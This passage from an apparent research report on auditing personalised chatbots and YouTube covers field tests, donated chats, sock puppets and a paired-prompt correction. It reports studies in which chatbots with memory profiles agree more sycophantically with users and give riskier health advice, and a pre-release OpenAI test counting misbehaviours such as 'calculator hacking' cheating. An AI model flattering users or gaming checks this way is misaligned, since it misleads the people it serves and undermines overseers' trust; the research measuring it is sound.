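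Papadamou, Zannettou and colleagues (2020), in *It is just a flu*, used invented users and found that watch history had a larger effect on search results. They created three Google accounts with the same age and gender, and had each watch 100 videos about science, pseudoscience or both. In December 2020 they searched from each account, and from a browser with no account, for videos on COVID-19, vaccines, masks and the flat Earth theory. The table shows, for each account and the browser, what share of the distinct videos found were pseudoscientific.

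| Part of YouTube | Science history | Pseudoscience history | Mixed history | No account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 6.6% | 10.9% | 10.3% | 9.8% |
| Home page | 2.4% | 9.8% | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| Video recommendations | 1.5% | 3.6% | 1.9% | 1.2% |

In search, the visitor with no account got more pseudoscience than the science viewer and less than the pseudoscience viewer. That visitor's figure would match the average across users of both kinds only if about three quarters of them were like the pseudoscience viewer. If most people are more like the science viewer, a clean sample of search results would overstate how much pseudoscience users see. A clean sample of the home page would understate it, because the visitor with no account got less pseudoscience there than anyone else.

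The differences in search were widest for the anti-vaccination searches, where the share was 10.0% for the science viewer, 15.0% without an account and 18.0% for the pseudoscience viewer. In a list of 20 results, that is a difference of one or two videos. Real people rarely watch 100 videos on a single theme, which may be one reason Juneja and colleagues found so little personalisation.

For search, a visitor with no history was therefore probably a reasonable stand-in for an ordinary user. A difference of one or two videos in 20 could not explain the contrast that Allgaier found between "climate change" and "geoengineering". But one fewer opposing video per search term would have removed their narrow overall majority. Both studies also came after most of his searches and covered other topics, and neither tested Tor. His method would have been much less suitable for finding out which videos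 YouTube recommends to people.

### A field test with 800 chatbot users

Comparable tests of chatbots are hard to find. The main one is a field evaluation by Angelina Wang, Ho and Koyejo, who recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, drawn evenly from Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted each of 13 prompts into a new chat, and copied the answers into a survey.

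Nine of the prompts each asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants, credit cards or companies the user might like. Two were multiple-choice questions from a college medicine test. The last two asked whether it was ethically acceptable to do something, such as skip a walk with a friend who always makes the speaker pick up after his dog.

The researchers sent the same prompts through the API to the models that the participants had used, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also tried three kinds of sock puppet, each of which placed some text about a simulated user before the prompt:

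- a randomly chosen conversation from WildChat
- a WildChat conversation on a subject close to that of the prompt
- a short profile of an invented person, such as a village mayor who wants better health services.

On all nine recommendation prompts, participants' accounts gave more varied answers than the API. When asked for companies, the API named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in participants' accounts. Answers to the medical questions also varied more in the accounts, and on one question participants received all four possible choices.

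Of the three sock puppets, the invented profile usually gave the most varied recommendations, sometimes more varied than the real accounts'. But two sets of answers can be equally varied and still recommend different companies, so this doesn't prove that the invented profiles reproduced what users received.

In a further test, the researchers had ten simulated users of two of these kinds ask 514 academic questions. Gemini scored lower with every simulated user than in any of its plain API runs. For 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave the users with a WildChat history at least one answer that had not appeared in ten plain runs. Some of these answers must be due to chance, since ten more plain runs would also have produced a few new ones, but the researchers do not report how many.

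The main weakness of the field test is its baseline of API answers, which lack the other features of the app as well as the user's history. Some of the fall from 93% to 35% may therefore come from the app, and some from participants' locations, especially for restaurants. A third set of answers, from clean sessions in the same apps, would have separated the effect of history from the effects of app and location.

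The instructions may also have made the accounts more personalised than usual. ChatGPT users had to have memory switched on, and the survey invited them to fill in their custom instructions. People who worry about privacy were probably under-represented. Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, only half finished, and some of those who left said they were reluctant to log in to a chatbot or create an account.

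Participants did not always follow the procedure. The researchers checked 50 of the links participants gave as proof of their chats. Fifteen did not work and three led to the wrong question. Of the other 32, four showed earlier conversation in what should have been a new chat.

Finally, the test can't provide an error rate. Only four of its questions had a correct answer, and the researchers chose those because the API's answers to them already varied. Both models are also several generations old. The results are good evidence that the recommendations in an API sample can differ greatly from those people get, but an auditor who wants to know how a user's history affects factual errors in a current chatbot would need a new test.

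### Memory and sycophancy

Sycophancy is the property with the most evidence that a user's history matters. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at US colleges use the study's chatbot for two weeks, for anything they would normally ask. Each student sent about 90 queries. The researchers then described ten personal conflicts to five models, with and without a memory profile summarising one student's conversations. Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong in all ten. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the narrator had done anything wrong.

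| Model | Sycophantic answers without a history | Change with a memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | Not significant |

When the first three models received the conversations themselves instead of a summary, sycophancy rose by only 2 to 12 points. The summaries came with an instruction to personalise the answer, so this instruction may have had more effect than the information about the student. Companies write their own instructions for using memory, and these could have a stronger or weaker effect. Unrelated conversations from a public dataset also raised sycophancy, by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama, so part of the effect may not depend on information about the user.

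Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models at Meta. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented people, each designed to elicit agreement, and counted only inappropriate agreement, in which a model accepts a claim that it should have corrected or qualified. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the person just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. The rate rose for all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

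A profile of a different person made little difference, which suggests that the match between the profile and the message matters. The increase also shrank, to 2.4 points, when a long series of science and coding questions came between the profile and the message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that their figures do not estimate how often this happens to users, whose stored memories may be sparse or inaccurate.

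*PersistBench* (2026) measured the effect of removing memories by giving five models 200 prompts designed to test for sycophancy, with and without the stored memories paired with each prompt. Sycophancy fell substantially without the memories, but about 30% of answers still failed the test. That figure may be too high because the language model that graded the answers was given the memories in both cases. It may therefore have marked some answers as agreeing with a belief that the tested model had never received.

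In all three studies the researchers supplied the memories, so none of them measures what happens in a chatbot app. The results mostly show more sycophancy with memories, so a clean sample will probably understate it. An auditor can't use them to set the size of the correction, because the effect was close to zero in some models and more than 20 points in others.

A user's history can also determine whether an answer is right. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a language model rate donated health conversations twice, first on their own and then with what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. The answers were the same both times, but the share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About one in four conversations that had seemed safe turned out to be unsafe for the person who asked. For example, fasting carries little risk for a healthy adult but can be dangerous for someone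 with an ulcer or an eating disorder. A clean session has no user history, so the auditor would mark the advice as safe. The exact increase is uncertain because no clinician checked the ratings, but the problem affects any audit of personal advice.

Memory may even change what people write. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Participants came to feel closer to the chatbot and find it more useful at about the same rate with and without memory. But the number of personal details in their messages grew faster if the chatbot had a summary of the earlier sessions. The researchers had not planned this comparison as one of their main tests, so the result needs confirmation. If it holds, long-term users send different prompts from new users, and an auditor can't simply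 combine the average prompt with the average history.

### Five ways to learn about real users

| Method | Cost | Privacy | Selection bias | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field evaluation | Payment for each participant's time | Answers may reveal what the chatbot has stored about a person | Misses people who won't log in or who drop out | Another team can repeat it with new participants |
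| Donated chats | Payment for donors, then cleaning and coding | Researchers receive whole histories | Donors may differ from other users | Others can, if the researchers may share the chats |
| Sock puppets | Low | No real user's data | The auditor decides which histories to include | Anyone with the scripts |
| AI agents acting as users | Accounts and model use, often for weeks | No participants' data | The auditor chooses the personas, perhaps from survey data | Anyone with the instructions and enough accounts |
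| Provider's test on its own traffic | Low for the company | The company already has the chats, but has to protect them | Leaves out people who opt out, and some products | Only the company |

#### Field evaluations

A field evaluation can include only a few prompts per person. Wang, Ho and Koyejo stopped at 13 because people in their pilots gave up on longer surveys. An auditor with a long list of prompts can give each participant a different handful. A browser extension could send more, as one did in the YouTube study, but fewer people may agree to install one. Of 400 people who qualified for that study, 99 took part.

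The auditor's prompts can also become part of a participant's history. If someone pastes in a leading question about vaccines, the chatbot may later answer them as if they doubt vaccines. Juneja and colleagues had their extension delete the searches and views it had added to each account. In a chatbot audit, participants should delete the test chats and any memories the chatbot saved from them.

#### Donated chats

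Donated chats contain real prompts and the answers real accounts received, so researchers can use them to estimate the target quantity directly for the people who donate. In the European Union, users can obtain their chats under the data protection law, the GDPR, as Karnam and colleagues' participants did.

Most people who are asked may not donate, though. The donors in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* came from an earlier study with 2,884 participants, of whom 767 (27%) completed it and donated their ChatGPT history. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated chats from Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, with participants who did not. Donors had typically used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves and were more often single. People with higher well-being and those who used the service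 most intensively were less likely to donate.

The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and uses it to correct the results. The correction is only as reliable as its assumptions about why people donate, and it can't make up for the absence of people the study never approached. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that their panel of ChatGPT users leaves out people who use Gemini or the assistants inside WhatsApp and search engines.

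Donors can limit what they share. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a browser extension that lets people submit single ChatGPT conversations with a satisfaction rating. People will probably choose conversations that were unusually good or bad, so the collection can reveal new kinds of failure but not how common they are. In contrast, 212 Indian participants in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) donated their chats along with their Google and YouTube search histories and their YouTube viewing histories. This could help an auditor study the effect of linked data, but the more records people donate, the easier they are to identify, even without their names.

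The chats that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected also go back to December 2022, so an average over all of them partly reflects models that people can no longer use.

#### Sock puppets and AI agents

A sock puppet is the cheapest way to test whether a particular kind of history changes the answers, but it may skip an important step. Zannettou found that ChatGPT, more than the user, determines what is stored, and an auditor who writes a history straight into the prompt bypasses this selection. To include it, the auditor has to have the puppet talk to the chatbot for a while so that the product builds its own memories.

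AI agents could hold those conversations. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used such agents to audit the social network X for 24 days after the 2024 US election. A language model ran each of 1,120 accounts. It read the posts X showed and decided which to like and whom to follow, according to one of 14 personas based on census and survey data.

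Eighty accounts shared each persona, but some displayed a different age, gender or location. This let the researchers separate the effect of a user's profile on X's feed from the effect of their behaviour, which is nearly impossible with real people. Averaged over all accounts, the profile details had little effect, but for some personas they changed the feed noticeably, in different directions.

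The agents could chat with a chatbot for several weeks before asking the auditor's questions. But an agent told to act like a retired farmer may not write like one.

#### Providers' tests

A company can avoid most of these problems because it already has its users' conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method tested at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The researchers cut off real conversations after a user's message and had a new model write the next answer. A second model then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in those answers. After the release, the researchers measured how often the same kinds of misbehaviour occurred in real use.

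The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The least accurate was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", which was predicted to appear in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers but appeared in 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose because the test did not fully reproduce the product, including its tools. Changes in what users asked mattered less. An auditor with perfectly representative prompts can therefore still be far off if they don't use the real product.

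The conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts and chats with attachments. They published only aggregate figures, and Hicke and Tomlinson at Microsoft reported only averages across more than 200 users. This protects users, but outsiders can't examine the answers behind the figures. Outsiders can still run a rougher version of OpenAI's test, since Williams and colleagues found that conversations from the public WildChat dataset gave weaker but still useful predictions.

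### Correcting the estimate with paired prompts

The method for combining API and app answers can also combine a large clean sample with a small field evaluation. Each prompt in the field evaluation goes to a participant's own account and to a clean session on the same plan, in the same country and at about the same time. The participant can send the prompt twice, once in a normal chat and once in the product's temporary mode, much like the two windows in the YouTube study. The auditor should first check that the temporary mode leaves out custom instructions as well as memory.

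The average difference within the pairs estimates the bias from the missing histories:

*corrected error rate* = *clean error rate* + (*users' rate in the pairs* − *clean rate in the pairs*).

Suppose 12% of 2,000 clean answers contain an error. On 300 other prompts, sent in pairs, 17% of users' answers and 13% of the clean answers contain one. The corrected estimate is

12% + (17% − 13%) = 16%.

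To find its standard error, the auditor scores each pair as 1 if only the user's answer contains an error, −1 if only the clean answer does, and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are 30 pairs of the first kind and 18 of the second. The average score is 12/300, or 4 points, and the standard deviation is

√(48/300 − 0.04<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 0.4.

The standard error of the average difference is 0.4/√300, or about 2.3 points. The standard error of the clean sample is √(0.12 × 0.88/2,000), or about 0.7 points. If the two samples are independent, their variances add up, so the standard error of the corrected estimate is

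√(2.3<sup>2</sup> + 0.7<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 2.4 points.

The 95% range is roughly 11% to 21%. The clean sample alone would have given a narrower range of 10.6% to 13.4%, which excludes 16%.

The 4-point difference could be due to chance, since with 300 pairs its margin of error is about 4.5 points. Correcting for it removes the bias on average but adds this uncertainty to the estimate. The correction reduces the average squared error if the true bias is larger than about 2.3 points. An auditor with good reason to expect a smaller bias, such as an earlier test of the same product that found almost none, may do better to leave the estimate uncorrected.

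The correction also isn't always better than simply reporting the 17% error rate in the answers users received. That rate has a standard error of √(0.17 × 0.83/300), or about 2.2 points, slightly less than the corrected estimate's. As with the API, the correction is more precise only if the two answers in a pair usually agree. If only the user's answer were wrong in 18 pairs and only the clean answer in 6, the difference would still be 4 points, but the corrected estimate's standard error would fall to 1.8 points. The correction is also safer when the 300 prompts are unusually easy or hard, because only the difference between the two error rates has to be typical of other prompts, not the rates themselves.

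These figures assume that the pairs are independent. If 30 participants send ten prompts each, each person's history affects ten pairs. If the differences from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 pairs contain only as much information as about 158 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 2.4 to 3.3 points. Recruiting more participants and giving each fewer prompts is therefore better.

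The participants should also be people who ask about the subject. If people who ask chatbots about vaccines have unusual histories, a general panel would give the wrong correction. The auditor can recruit people who have recently asked such questions, then weight heavy and light users, or free and paid accounts, by their share of the answers. The correction applies only to the property the auditor measured, so the auditor needs a separate comparison for sycophancy, although the same participants and prompts can provide it.
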